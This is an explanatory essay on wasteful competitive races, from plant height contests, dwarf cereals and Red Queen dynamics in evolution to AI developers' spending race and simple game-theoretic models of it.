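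The researchers ran the model for nine combinations of latitude and site productivity. In each, they compared the shape at which evolution stopped with the shape that would maximize the forest's net primary production, the carbon that plants capture minus what they use for their own upkeep. The two shapes were generally very different. Top-heavy crowns evolved almost everywhere, including on some poor sites at high latitudes where a forest of such trees produced very little.

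The need to grow extra wood did not stop this race by itself. The race stopped only when the researchers also accounted for the fact that a tree can't move its branches upwards as it grows. To keep a top-heavy crown, it has to shed its lower branches and grow new ones higher up. The model is good evidence that competition for light can hold a forest far below its maximum production. However, all the trees in it matured at the same fixed height, so it measures the waste in the shape of the crown but not in the length of the trunk.

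### Plants that match their neighbours

Plants of the same species in a crowded stand are often about the same height, and experiments show that they actively adjust their growth. Botany One's *Height growth regulation in a crowded stand* describes how Nagashima and Hikosaka grew potted *Chenopodium album*, a common weed, at high density and then lifted or lowered some of the pots. The lifted plants slowed their upward growth and ended up about as tall as the others, though they could have captured more light by keeping their lead.

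The treatment also changed stem thickness, which suggests that plants trade height against the risk of falling over. In a related experiment, researchers raised or lowered plants by 10 centimetres and tied some to stakes so that the wind couldn't bend them. The staked plants did not converge on their neighbours' height, and neither did plants surrounded by artificial plants. Light from living neighbours and the bending of the stem therefore both seem to guide growth. In another study, staked sweetgum saplings grew upwards so fast that they could no longer support their own weight.

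Individual advantage can explain this matching without any cooperation to limit the race. A plant already level with the top of the stand has little more light to gain by growing taller, and a longer, thinner stem is more likely to break. Stopping there is best for the individual plant, even if the whole stand is much taller than it would need to be without competition.

Crowding also makes plants grow taller. *On the capacity for rapid adaptation and plastic responses to herbivory* reports that *Plectritis congesta*, a small annual herb, was 115–285% taller when grown with eight neighbours than with none. The neighbours' average height had only a weak effect, so the plants seem to have responded more to being crowded than to how tall their rivals were.

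Plants often stop competing for height when they cannot outgrow their neighbours. In *Decision-making in plants under competition*, Gruntman, Groß and colleagues (2017) simulated neighbours of different heights and densities around the creeping plant *Potentilla reptans*. The plant grew upwards most when the neighbours were dense but short. Among tall neighbours, it grew thinner leaves that work better in shade. According to the John Innes Centre's *How plants become good neighbours in times of stress*, seedlings in deep shade also stop stretching, because they could never grow taller than their larger neighbours.

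Trees can make a similar choice. According to a model in *A tree's quest for light*, a tree does better to stay low and widen its crown if the canopy is above a certain height. This threshold differs between species, so some compete for the canopy while others live beneath it. In the ten-plant contest, by contrast, every plant keeps using up resources until it has almost none left.

### Short wheat and rice

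Natural selection can't keep a stand of plants below its evolutionarily stable height, because taller plants would spread by shading their neighbours. A breeder can keep the stand shorter by choosing the variety whose whole plot yields the most grain, since a plant that takes light from its neighbours raises the plot's yield only if it turns that light into more grain than they would have. Dwarf cereals are therefore the best available test of what plants gain when they all put less into height.

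In the 1960s and 1970s, breeders gave wheat *Rht* genes that make its stems respond less to gibberellin, a growth hormone. By the late 1990s, more than 70% of the wheat varieties grown worldwide carried one of the original dwarfing genes, according to *The Impact of the Wheat Rht-B1b Semi-Dwarfing Allele on Photosynthesis*. Rice breeders made a similar change with the gene *sd1*.

*Rht8 gene as an alternate dwarfing gene* gives the fall in the average height of wheat varieties:

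| Region | Earlier height | Later height | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 150 cm | 90 cm | 40% |
| China | 107 cm | about 90 cm | about 16% |
| North-western India | over 130 cm | 84 cm | at least 35% |

Estimates of how much each gene shortens wheat differ. *Improving Lodging Resistance* reports that each of the two main genes alone shortened British and German wheat by 14–17%, and both together by 42%. *Genetic analysis and mapping of dwarf gene without yield penalty* gives about 20% for one gene and 24% for the other.

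Yields rose dramatically, but only part of the increase came from reduced competition. Dwarf plants put less material into stems and more into grain, which raises the harvest index, the share of the crop's above-ground weight that is grain. Short stems are also less prone to toppling, which farmers call lodging, so farmers can give short wheat more fertiliser. *GA-Responsive Dwarfing Gene Rht12 Affects the Developmental and Agronomic Traits* attributes the high yields of the period to all of these effects.

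Only the material saved on stems is a direct gain from ending the race. The extra grain comes from fertiliser, and wild plants would not get it by growing shorter. Toppling is harder to classify because it is partly a result of the race, since tall stems make it more likely, but *Agronomic Trait Analysis and Genetic Mapping of a New Wheat Semidwarf Gene* explains that heavy fertiliser and irrigation make it worse by lengthening the stems further.

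To separate the effects, researchers could grow tall and short versions of the same variety with the same fertiliser and support some of the tall plants with nets. The yields below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Crop | Fertiliser | Yield, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Tall | Little | 3.0 |
| Short | Little | 3.4 |
| Tall, free to topple | Heavy | 4.0 |
| Tall, held up by nets | Heavy | 5.0 |
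| Short | Heavy | 5.6 |

A farmer who replaced tall wheat and little fertiliser with short wheat and heavy fertiliser would gain 2.6 tonnes. Fertiliser accounts for 2.0 tonnes of this, and the material saved on stems for the other 0.6. Without short stems, toppling would reduce the gain from fertiliser by one tonne. With little fertiliser, ending the height race would gain only 0.4 tonnes. The whole increase in yield is therefore a poor measure of the yield lost to the race.

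The real sizes of these gains may be quite different, and they can't be calculated from height, because a 40% shorter stem doesn't translate into a known amount of extra grain. The higher harvest index supports the claim that tall wheat was wasting material on stems, but the evidence on how much it wasted is weaker.

Short wheat also has drawbacks. Varieties with the two main dwarfing genes need ample water and nitrogen to reach their full yield, and they often yield less than taller varieties in heat or drought, according to *Deletion of TaBSK3‐2B attenuates BR signaling to regulate the Rht4 semi‐dwarf phenotype*. One reason is that the genes also shorten the sheath that protects the shoot as it pushes up through the soil, so seedlings emerge poorly when farmers sow deep to reach moisture. The shorter sheath is a side effect of these particular genes and does not show that tall stems help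 a crop in dry conditions.

### The forest of friendship

The Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Wheat and rice fields are "forests of friendship"* recounts Dawkins's idea that if trees could make a "pact of friendship" to limit their heights, each tree would save energy, and the forest would be "more efficient as a forest". Trees can't make such a pact, but according to the post, breeders and farmers have imposed one on wheat and rice.

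Suppose every plant in a field of short wheat produces 100 grains, and a mutation makes one plant taller. It shades its neighbours and produces 120 grains. The farmer keeps a random sample of the harvest as seed, so the tall type leaves 1.2 times as many descendants as the short type. If that ratio holds as the tall type spreads, it grows from one plant in a million to half the field in 76 harvests.

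Once every plant is tall, none can shade the others, and each produces only 90 grains because it must build a longer stem. A short plant in this field would produce 75, so the short type can't come back. In terms of Frank and Slatkin's equation, the gain is 20 grains and the loss is 30, so each plant ends up producing 10 fewer grains than at the start, even though natural selection favours the tall type at every stage.

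Farmers can prevent this by sowing fresh seed from a breeder, so that tall plants that appear in the field leave no descendants. But Wageningen University & Research's *How knowledge of natural selection may help improve crop breeding and management* warns that farming can also start or worsen such races. For example, a farmer who keeps seed from the largest plants in a field may be choosing the plants that took the most from their neighbours. The notice also mentions races over roots and over flowers, in which plants grow larger flowers than their neighbours to attract more pollinators.

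### Restraint among relatives

The pact could hold without a breeder if neighbours were closely related, because a plant that shades a relative reduces the spread of their shared genes. In the two-plant contest, suppose that a rival's seed counts for a fraction R of a plant's own seed, where R is their relatedness. Each plant then does best to spend 25·(1 − R). Unrelated plants spend 25 and net 25, as before. Full siblings, for whom R is ½, spend 12.5 and net 37.5. Genetically identical plants spend nothing and net 50.

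Rankin and colleagues explain that selection favours restraint if individuals interact with relatives nearby while their descendants compete with the whole population. But if seeds fall close to their parents, the extra seeds that restraint produces mostly crowd out other relatives, and much of the benefit disappears. Rankin and colleagues list competition for water as a case in which relatedness or space between neighbouring plants can prevent the waste.

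Kinship can also strengthen a race between families. In bacterial films, some cells produce polymers that push their descendants up towards the oxygen and suffocate neighbours that make no polymer. The film as a whole is less productive, just as a stand of plants is when height takes a lot of resources. Related cells benefit one another by outcompeting other families.

### The wood and the habitat

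The forest of friendship would have hardly any wood. Farrior writes that competition between plants drives the growth of woody biomass, which stores more carbon than any other living material. In 2014, plants took up about 27% of the carbon that people emitted by burning fossil fuels and changing how they use land. How much they will take up in future depends partly on how much wood competing trees grow. Tall forests also provide hollow trunks for owls and support for climbing plants.

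Selection favoured longer trunks because they raised a tree's leaves above those of its neighbours, and it would have favoured them just as much if wood were useless to every other species. Even though other species benefit, the race can be wasteful for the trees, as the race to stay open later was for the shops. But owls, unlike the shops' customers, have no influence on the race, so there is no reason to expect the owls' gains to balance the trees' losses.

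Growers limit or encourage the height race depending on which part of the plant they want. Wheat growers sow short varieties because they want seeds. Timber growers want stems, so they often plant trees close together to make them grow straight trunks with few low branches.

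## Three ideas called the Red Queen

In a forest or a wheat field, plants race against other plants like themselves. Many organisms also compete with other species, such as predators and parasites, which evolve in response to them. Biologists call the result Red Queen dynamics, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who explains to Alice that in her country it takes constant running to stay in the same place. People use the name for three different ideas:

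- **Constant extinction risk.** Species keep adapting, but their risk of dying out doesn't fall.
- **Escalation.** Enemies push each other towards more extreme traits, as when foxes and rabbits both get faster.
- **Cycling.** Hosts and parasites keep changing their genes, but no trait grows.

### A risk that does not change with age

The name comes from Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, who proposed a "new evolutionary law" in 1973. He used the lifespans of about 25,000 groups of organisms, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He found that within a group of ecologically similar lineages, old and young ones are about equally likely to die out in the next million years. He had wanted to show that the risk of extinction rises with age, according to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's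 Hypothesis* (Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth, 2017).

*Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (Van Valen, 1979) gives the mathematics. If the risk of extinction is constant, the share of lineages that reach age x is e^(−ax), where a is the extinction rate. Half of them die out within 0.693/a, and a lineage of any age lasts another 1/a on average. If a is 0.2 per million years, half the species die out within 3.5 million years, and a species that has already lasted ten million years will last five million more on average, the same as a new one.

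His explanation was that interacting organisms share a roughly constant amount of energy, an argument he developed further in *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy*. Suppose ten species share 1,000 units, and one evolves a way to take nine more. The others lose one unit each on average, so selection favours any adaptation that wins it back. Each species' competitors therefore keep making its environment worse, much as Fisher expected for types within a species. Adaptation makes up for these losses but doesn't create a lasting margin of safety.

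The law could hold even if this explanation were wrong. Glasses in a café don't compete, but they break at random, so an old glass is about as likely to break today as a new one. Droughts or volcanic eruptions that strike regardless of a species' age would also produce a constant risk of extinction.

### Tests of the law

The law has held up well for mammals. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (Žliobaitė, 2024) tested it on mammal species, whereas earlier tests had used genera or families. In the six largest orders, which include rodents, carnivores and primates, the share of surviving species fell with age as a constant risk of extinction predicts. Some smaller orders did not fit, and neither did humans' extinct relatives, although the data on them are few and uncertain.

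Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues (2025), in *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*, used more than 20,000 fossil finds from the past 145 million years. They found that young species, especially those less than four million years old, died out more often than older ones throughout the period. The paper also lists groups in which earlier studies found that extinction risk rises or falls with age. The table adds two results from *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* and *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact*.

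| Group | Which lineages were more likely to die out |
|---|---|
| Sharks and rays | Young |
| Ammonoids, bryozoans, mammalian carnivores | Young |
| Trilobites, conodonts, North American mammals | Old |
| Insects around the end-Permian extinction | No difference in stable periods, old during the extinction |
| Dinosaurs of the Late Cretaceous | No difference overall, old in the last ten million years |

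Mammalian carnivores appear as an exception here, although they fitted the law in Žliobaitė's analysis. Van Valen's own simulations show that a roughly straight survivorship curve is a weak test of the law. When he mixed equal numbers of lineages from groups with different extinction rates, he could hardly detect the mixture unless the rates differed by a factor of about three. A group can therefore appear to follow the law even though some of its members are much more likely to go extinct than others.

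Such differences can also make older genera seem safer even when each genus remains as vulnerable as it was at the start. Suppose each extinction event kills half of all fragile genera and a tenth of all tough ones, and a group starts with 100 of each. The first event kills 30% of the genera. The survivors are 50 fragile and 90 tough genera, so the second event kills only 24%.

The preprint *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this could explain why older marine genera survive better. In its model, each genus has a fixed toughness, and luck also affects whether it survives an event. With only the amount of luck fitted to the data, the predicted chances of survival correlated at 0.95 with the real ones. Letting genera become tougher with age hardly improved the fit. This supports Van Valen's view that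 lineages do not become safer by lasting longer, but it does not support the idea that all members of a group have the same extinction rate.

Žliobaitė and colleagues also tested his explanation, using fossils of large mammals. They measured competition by the average number of genera at a site, and environmental change by the wear resistance of the animals' teeth, which reflects the vegetation. They then calculated how closely each measure correlated with the rates at which genera reached their peak (when they occupied the most sites) and died out.

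| Region | Periods compared | Competition and peaks | Competition and extinctions | Environment and extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 18 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Europe | 13 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Turkana Basin, East Africa | 6 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Žliobaitė and colleagues conclude that competition mainly determines when a genus stops expanding, while the environment matters more in its eventual extinction. If so, Van Valen's explanation applies to the start of the decline and only partly to extinction itself. But the correlations come from very few periods, and in Turkana competition was at least as closely linked to extinction as the environment was.

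Even if his explanation is right, it doesn't show that the competition is wasteful. A fixed supply of energy meets the condition of position, since a species can gain only if others lose. But an adaptation, such as a better way of digesting grass, may put little burden on its bearers. If every species stopped adapting, they would keep the same shares of energy and avoid only the burden of the adaptations.

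Competitors can also improve a great deal without gaining on each other. In *Does the Red Queen reign in the kingdom of digital organisms?*, Wilke experimented with computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. He started each population with identical programs and marked half of them. When the starting program was a damaged one that could improve in many ways, both halves became much fitter and took turns in the lead. One half still displaced the other in the end, and sooner than when improvements were rare.

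### Running for life or for dinner

In a 1979 article on arms races between and within species, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that predator and prey have unequal stakes in a chase. A rabbit that is caught dies and cannot breed again, while a fox that fails to catch one misses only a meal and can still have cubs after many failed chases. Selection should therefore favour speed more strongly in rabbits, which would explain why rabbits usually get away.

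We can work this out with the contest model we used for two plants competing for light. Suppose each animal's chance of winning a chase equals its share of their combined effort on speed. Escaping is worth 100 units to the rabbit, winning is worth 25 to the fox, and each animal loses one unit of value for every unit of effort. In the stable outcome, the rabbit puts in four times as much effort as the fox, the same ratio as their stakes.

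| | Rabbit spends | Fox spends | Rabbit escapes | Rabbit nets | Fox nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable race | 16 | 4 | 80% | 64 | 1 |
| Both halve their effort | 8 | 2 | 80% | 72 | 3 |

This race meets all three conditions for waste. Only relative speed matters, speed uses up resources, and both animals would do better if both slowed down. But if rabbits spent only 8, a fox that spent about 6 would net 4.7 instead of 3, so foxes would soon get faster again.

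The argument about life and dinner leaves out how often each animal runs. A rabbit may face only one serious chase in its life, but a fox uses its legs in every hunt. Suppose each dinner is worth 0.25 to a fox. If it hunts 100 rabbits in its life, its total stake in fast legs is 25, as in the table. If it hunts 400, the stake is 100, the same as the rabbit's. Each then spends 25, and half the rabbits get caught. The principle is therefore most likely to hold when the predator has plenty of other food, and when the prey often meets that predator.

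### Simulated predators and prey

Enemies can change strategy instead of escalating. A rabbit that starts to zigzag, for example, may escape just as well as one that runs faster. Biologists can rarely follow such changes over thousands of generations, so Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, studied them in Avida, the software that Wilke had used.

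The simulated prey were programs that moved around a grid looking for food. The researchers ran 30 populations in which programs could evolve to eat other programs and 30 in which they could not, each for about 19,500 prey generations. They measured complexity as the share of a program's decisions that used information from its senses.

There was some escalation. By the end, prey that had evolved with predators used sensory information in 9.4% of their decisions, compared with 5.0% for prey that had evolved alone. Later prey were also harder to catch. Predators from the middle of a run had an attack rate of 0.94 against the earliest prey from the same run, but only 0.64 against the latest.

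But the prey also got better at escaping during long periods in which their complexity hardly changed. They did this by trying different combinations of moving and turning, which Wagner and colleagues call a "strategy chase". Both sides ended up moving less than they had at their peak.

Evolving with predators also made the prey better at finding food. In worlds without predators, the researchers had prey that had evolved with predators compete against prey that had evolved alone. The first group won a median of 23.5 out of 30 contests, and the second won 7. This is probably because the ability to sense a predator and flee could also evolve into the ability to sense food and approach it.

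This result concerns only relative fitness, so it does not show that the populations with better foragers would grow larger. Wagner and colleagues did not test whether both sides would do better with less effort, so we can't tell whether the race was wasteful. A race can leave its competitors with abilities that are useful outside it, and an estimate of waste should subtract the value of those abilities.

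The side effect can also be harmful. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019) describes simulated hosts that earn rewards by predicting their surroundings, and parasites that take some of the reward by predicting the hosts. A host can escape its parasite by sometimes guessing at random, but it then predicts its surroundings less well. When parasites take a moderate share of the reward, hosts do best to guess at random just often enough to starve them, and they earn less than they would if parasites had never existed. When parasites take a very large share, they survive anyway, so random guessing doesn't help.

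### Cycles in which nothing grows

Hosts and parasites can also evolve forever without becoming more extreme. Suppose hosts are type A or type B, and parasites are type a, which infects only A, or type b, which infects only B. If most hosts are A, type a parasites find hosts easily and spread. Type A hosts then do badly, B becomes common, and type b parasites spread in turn. Biologists call this *negative frequency-dependent selection*, because a type does better when it is rare.

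The table follows a simple version in which each host meets one parasite and an infected host has half as many offspring as a healthy one. Each parasite type multiplies in proportion to the share of hosts it can infect.

| Generation | Hosts of type A | Parasites of type a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 6 | 29% | 53% |
| 9 | 44% | 8% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% |
| 15 | 79% | 98% |

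Neither species is better at attack or defence in generation 15 than at the start. A parasite that would do well in generation 12 would do badly in generation 6.

Biologists can tell cycling from escalation by exposing hosts to parasites from other times. If parasites are escalating, those from the future should infect today's hosts better than today's parasites do. If they are cycling, parasites should do best against the hosts they have recently adapted to, so parasites from the past and the future should both do worse against today's hosts.

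In 2007, Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues made this comparison with water fleas of the species *Daphnia magna* and a bacterium, *Pasteuria ramosa*, that makes them sterile. The water fleas' eggs and the bacterium's spores can lie dormant in mud for decades. The researchers took cores of mud from a Belgian pond, where each layer represented a few years, and revived both species. They then exposed water fleas from each layer to bacteria from the same layer, the one below and the one above.

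Bacteria from the same layer as the water fleas infected roughly two thirds of them, while bacteria from the layers below and above infected a little over half. The bacteria adapted to their hosts within a few years and lost the advantage just as quickly. Their ability to infect hosts from their own time showed no lasting rise, which fits cycling rather than escalation.

The bacteria did, however, become steadily more harmful to the water fleas they infected from the time they first appeared in the mud, and they reproduced better as a result. Two species can therefore cycle in one trait while another trait increases.

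The cycling itself does not meet the test for a wasteful race. A rare type of host gains by being different from other hosts, without putting more effort into defence. The hosts suffer a great deal from infection, but no host could relieve the others by holding back, because none is making extra effort that it could reduce.

### Why parasites may favour sex

Cycling may help explain why so many species reproduce sexually. An organism that can reproduce alone should have a large advantage, because about half the offspring of a sexual species are males, which lay no eggs. If each mother has 100 young, then starting from one female, a lineage without males has 10,000 egg-layers after two generations, while a lineage that is half male has 2,500.

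One proposed answer is that sex makes offspring harder for parasites to infect. The offspring of a self-fertilising lineage are nearly identical, so a parasite that adapts to one can infect them all. Sexual reproduction mixes genes from two parents and keeps producing rare types.

Levi Morran and colleagues tested this in 2011 with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose hermaphrodites can either fertilise themselves or mate with males. For 30 generations, they exposed some populations to a deadly bacterium, *Serratia marcescens*, and let it evolve along with the worms. Other populations got an unchanging strain of the bacterium, and a control group got no live *S. marcescens*.

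At the start, about 20% of reproduction was by mating. With coevolving bacteria, this share rose to more than 70% and stayed high. With the unchanging strain, the share rose at first and then fell back to the level of the controls. The researchers also bred worms that could only fertilise themselves. With coevolving bacteria, all of these populations died out within 20 generations, while populations that had to mate survived.

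The worms that mated did not escape the bacteria for good, since they had to keep mating to survive. But Morran and two colleagues had found in 2009 that mating also protected *C. elegans* populations from the build-up of harmful mutations.

This case partly meets the test for waste. Males lay no eggs, so producing them slows a population's growth. Worms facing the unchanging strain gave up most of the extra mating, so a truce with the bacteria would probably let worms produce far fewer males. But the truce would also have to benefit the bacteria, which Morran and colleagues did not test. With less mating, the worms would also lose some protection against harmful mutations.

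### Why truces between species are harder

Members of the same species sometimes restrain themselves without being forced to, as plants may when they grow among relatives. Foxes and rabbits are not related, so a fox that spares a rabbit does nothing to spread its own genes for restraint.

Members of a species can also settle a dispute with a harmless fight, as Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliators did against each other. A fox and a rabbit can't settle a chase harmlessly, because the fox eats only if the rabbit dies.

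The bigger obstacle is that each species also races against its own kind. Foxes evolve to be faster mainly because fast foxes catch rabbits that slower foxes miss, and a rabbit often survives by being faster than other rabbits. For both species to slow down, foxes would have to restrain other foxes while rabbits restrained other rabbits. If only the rabbits slowed down, the foxes would eat more of them.

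Species can cooperate with each other. Van Valen thought that they form coalitions, though generally not the best possible ones, and that differences from place to place can often lead to results resembling rational communication between them. Conflict between two species is most likely to ease when one can reproduce only if the other does. A parasite that passes only from a mother to her young has fewer hosts in the next generation if it makes her less fertile, so selection favours milder strains. By contrast, *Pasteuria* spreads through spores released from dead water fleas, so it can sterilise its host and still find new ones.

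## AI developers as competitors for position

Foxes and rabbits cannot agree to slow down. AI developers can talk to one another, sign agreements and ask governments for rules. Yet many people, including some who run these companies, describe them as caught in a race that none of them can leave. The claim that this race is wasteful depends on four premises:

1. The reward depends on being ahead.
2. Keeping up is costly.
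3. The developers' efforts cancel out, so all of them would do better if all did less.
4. No developer can safely stop alone.

The premises about position, cost and cancelling out match the conditions for a wasteful race. The premise about stopping explains why the race would continue even if every developer knew it was wasteful.

### How long a lead lasts and what it earns

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports. As of July 2026, the lead had changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median leading model had stayed on top for about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period lasted just over three months.

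These figures describe models, not companies. A company keeps the lead when its new model overtakes its own older one, so companies may stay ahead for longer than seven weeks. Even so, a developer that stopped improving its models would soon fall behind.

The premise holds only if falling behind reduces a developer's reward. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and it told investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of when they sell shares, so revenue is better evidence. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, so quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly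 to customers being disappointed by some Claude models and impressed by OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, though he also mentions problems over data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

Demand for AI has been growing so fast that a developer can lose ground to its rivals and still earn more, whereas a plant that falls behind its neighbours gets less light than before. Anthropic had a poor quarter relative to its rivals and still sold 47% more. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express) reports that customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Microsoft's chief financial officer told analysts in October that the company still had "demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). While computing power is short, a developer with the second-best model can probably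 sell most of what it can produce.

So the reward depends only partly on rank. It would depend on rank much more if a lead could become permanent. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it manages to "close the loop", which means using its models to develop their successors. If each model sped up work on the next, a lead of seven weeks might grow until nobody could close it. The lead has changed hands often since 2024, which gives no sign of this so far, but people still did much of the work of building each new model during that period.

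### What it costs to keep up

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks spending is likely to reach a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry slows down. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after such investments, was $62 billion over the preceding 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

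Not all of this spending is aimed at getting ahead. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the quarter. Much of the new computing power runs models for paying customers. The equipment also lasts longer than any one model stays in the lead. Google spent about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. Unlike a tree, which can't reuse its trunk after a rival grows above it, a company that loses the lead can rent its servers to somebody else.

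Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That was 55% of its revenue, down from 201% a year before. It had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. This loss fits the pattern in the contest for light among ten plants, where rivals used up 90% of the prize. But Anthropic's revenue also grew fourteenfold in a year, and companies growing that fast often spend ahead of their sales.

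By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to future spending of about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. Developers must book much of this capacity years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use. These commitments are good evidence for the premise that keeping up is costly, although nobody outside the companies can separate the cost of the race from the cost of serving customers.

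### The peacock and the advertising algorithm

In *Darwinian markets and sub-optimal AI*, the computer scientist Alan Dix compares the companies that sell online advertising to peacocks. Advertisers go wherever they get the most clicks for their money, so each company has to outdo the others, even though all of them would probably gain by cutting back together.

Suppose that running a social network costs ten times as much as running the algorithm that chooses its advertisements. If a new algorithm needs 50% more computing power and makes the advertisements 10% more effective, total costs rise by only about 5%, because the algorithm is a small part of them, but the company can charge advertisers 10% more.

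To follow the example further, suppose that the network costs 100, the algorithm costs 10 and advertising brings in 120.

| Situation | Income | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new algorithm | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| One company has it | 132 | 115 | 17 |
| All companies have it | 120 | 115 | 5 |
| One company goes back to the old one | 109 | 110 | −1 |

Once all the companies have the new algorithm, advertisers have no reason to pay any of them extra, and each makes half its original profit. None can return to the old algorithm without losing more. Dix adds that users lose privacy and that the extra computing produces carbon emissions.

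The example meets all the conditions for a wasteful race if advertisers' total spending is fixed. Dix argues that it nearly is, because people have limited screen time and money. He starts from a colleague's account of a paper in which much simpler algorithms performed nearly as well as the most complex ones, but he measures neither the costs nor the gains. He also assumes the ratio of ten to one, though he suspects the real ratio is much higher, which would strengthen his case. He acknowledges that different platforms suit different advertisers and that companies can adjust their prices, so the winner doesn't take everything.

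Dix calls the process runaway sexual selection, but no preference grows in his example. Advertisers' desire for clicks doesn't increase as algorithms get better at producing them, so the waste comes only from the competition for position.

His argument applies less well to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. A better advertising algorithm may only move a customer from one shop to another, but a model that finds a fault in a program has done something useful however good the rival models are. The developers' efforts therefore cancel each other out only in part.

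### A contest in which effort also helps rivals

The two-plant contest can show how much this matters. Replace the plants with two developers and the light with sales worth 100. Now suppose that every unit of effort by either developer also brings a benefit of b to both of them. Effort might do this by producing techniques that both can use, or by persuading more people to pay for AI. A developer that spends v against a rival that spends u nets

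100·v / (v + u) − v + b·(v + u)

An extra unit of effort now costs the developer 1 − b instead of one unit, because the developer gets b back. In the stable outcome, the extra sales from one more unit equal this lower cost, so each developer spends 25/(1 − b). The net gain at that level of spending is also 25/(1 − b).

| Benefit to each developer per unit of effort (b) | Each spends | Each nets | Each would net with no race | Change for each if both spend one unit less |
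|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | +1.0 |
| 0.3 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 50 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 50 | −0.2 |

At 0.3 the race is still wasteful, because each developer nets 35.7 but would net 50 if neither spent anything. At 0.6 each nets 62.5, so both are better off racing and would gain more if both raced harder. The turning point is 0.5, where one unit of effort returns one unit to the two developers combined.

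More competitors lower the turning point, as long as each receives the full benefit. With five developers the turning point is 0.2, so a benefit of 0.3 is enough to make the race worthwhile. Each developer then spends 22.9 and nets 31.4, compared with 20 if none spent anything.

Spending rises with the size of the benefit whether or not the race is wasteful, so a forecast of $740 billion in spending can't show which row of the table AI developers belong in.

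Nobody has measured b, but some evidence suggests it is above zero. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that other companies can adopt safety techniques once somebody publishes them, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is describing a benefit his own company gives its rivals. Sales have also grown rapidly at several companies at once, which suggests that the prize is not fixed. But developers work to prevent some of these benefits. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

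### Gains to users and risks to outsiders

Like the shops' customers, AI users may gain from a race that is wasteful for the competitors. At b = 0.3, the two developers spend a total of 71.4 units of effort and together end up 28.6 worse off than they would without a race. If users gained 0.5 from each unit of effort, they would gain 35.7 in total, and the race would leave the world 7.1 better off. If each unit also did 0.2 of harm to outsiders, the outsiders would lose 14.3, and the race would leave the world 7.1 worse off.

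Users do gain from AI models. People who pay for a model presumably expect it to be worth the price, and Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before. Some of these gains may be positional, if firms buy better models mainly to take business from one another. Rivalry also makes developers duplicate work, since several train models of about the same ability within months of each other. The duplication has some benefit for customers, who can switch if one company's service fails or its price rises.

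Computer security is a case where outsiders gain. In June 2026, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in their software. That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) links the rise to AI. Anthropic's partners had used the model to find and fix flaws before its public release. Everyone who uses the repaired software benefits, including people who have never paid for a model.

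The same ability can help attackers. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Users pay developers for products that help them but not for avoiding harm to outsiders, so competition can push developers to take risks that other people bear.

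### A race in which the effort is risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this possibility in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

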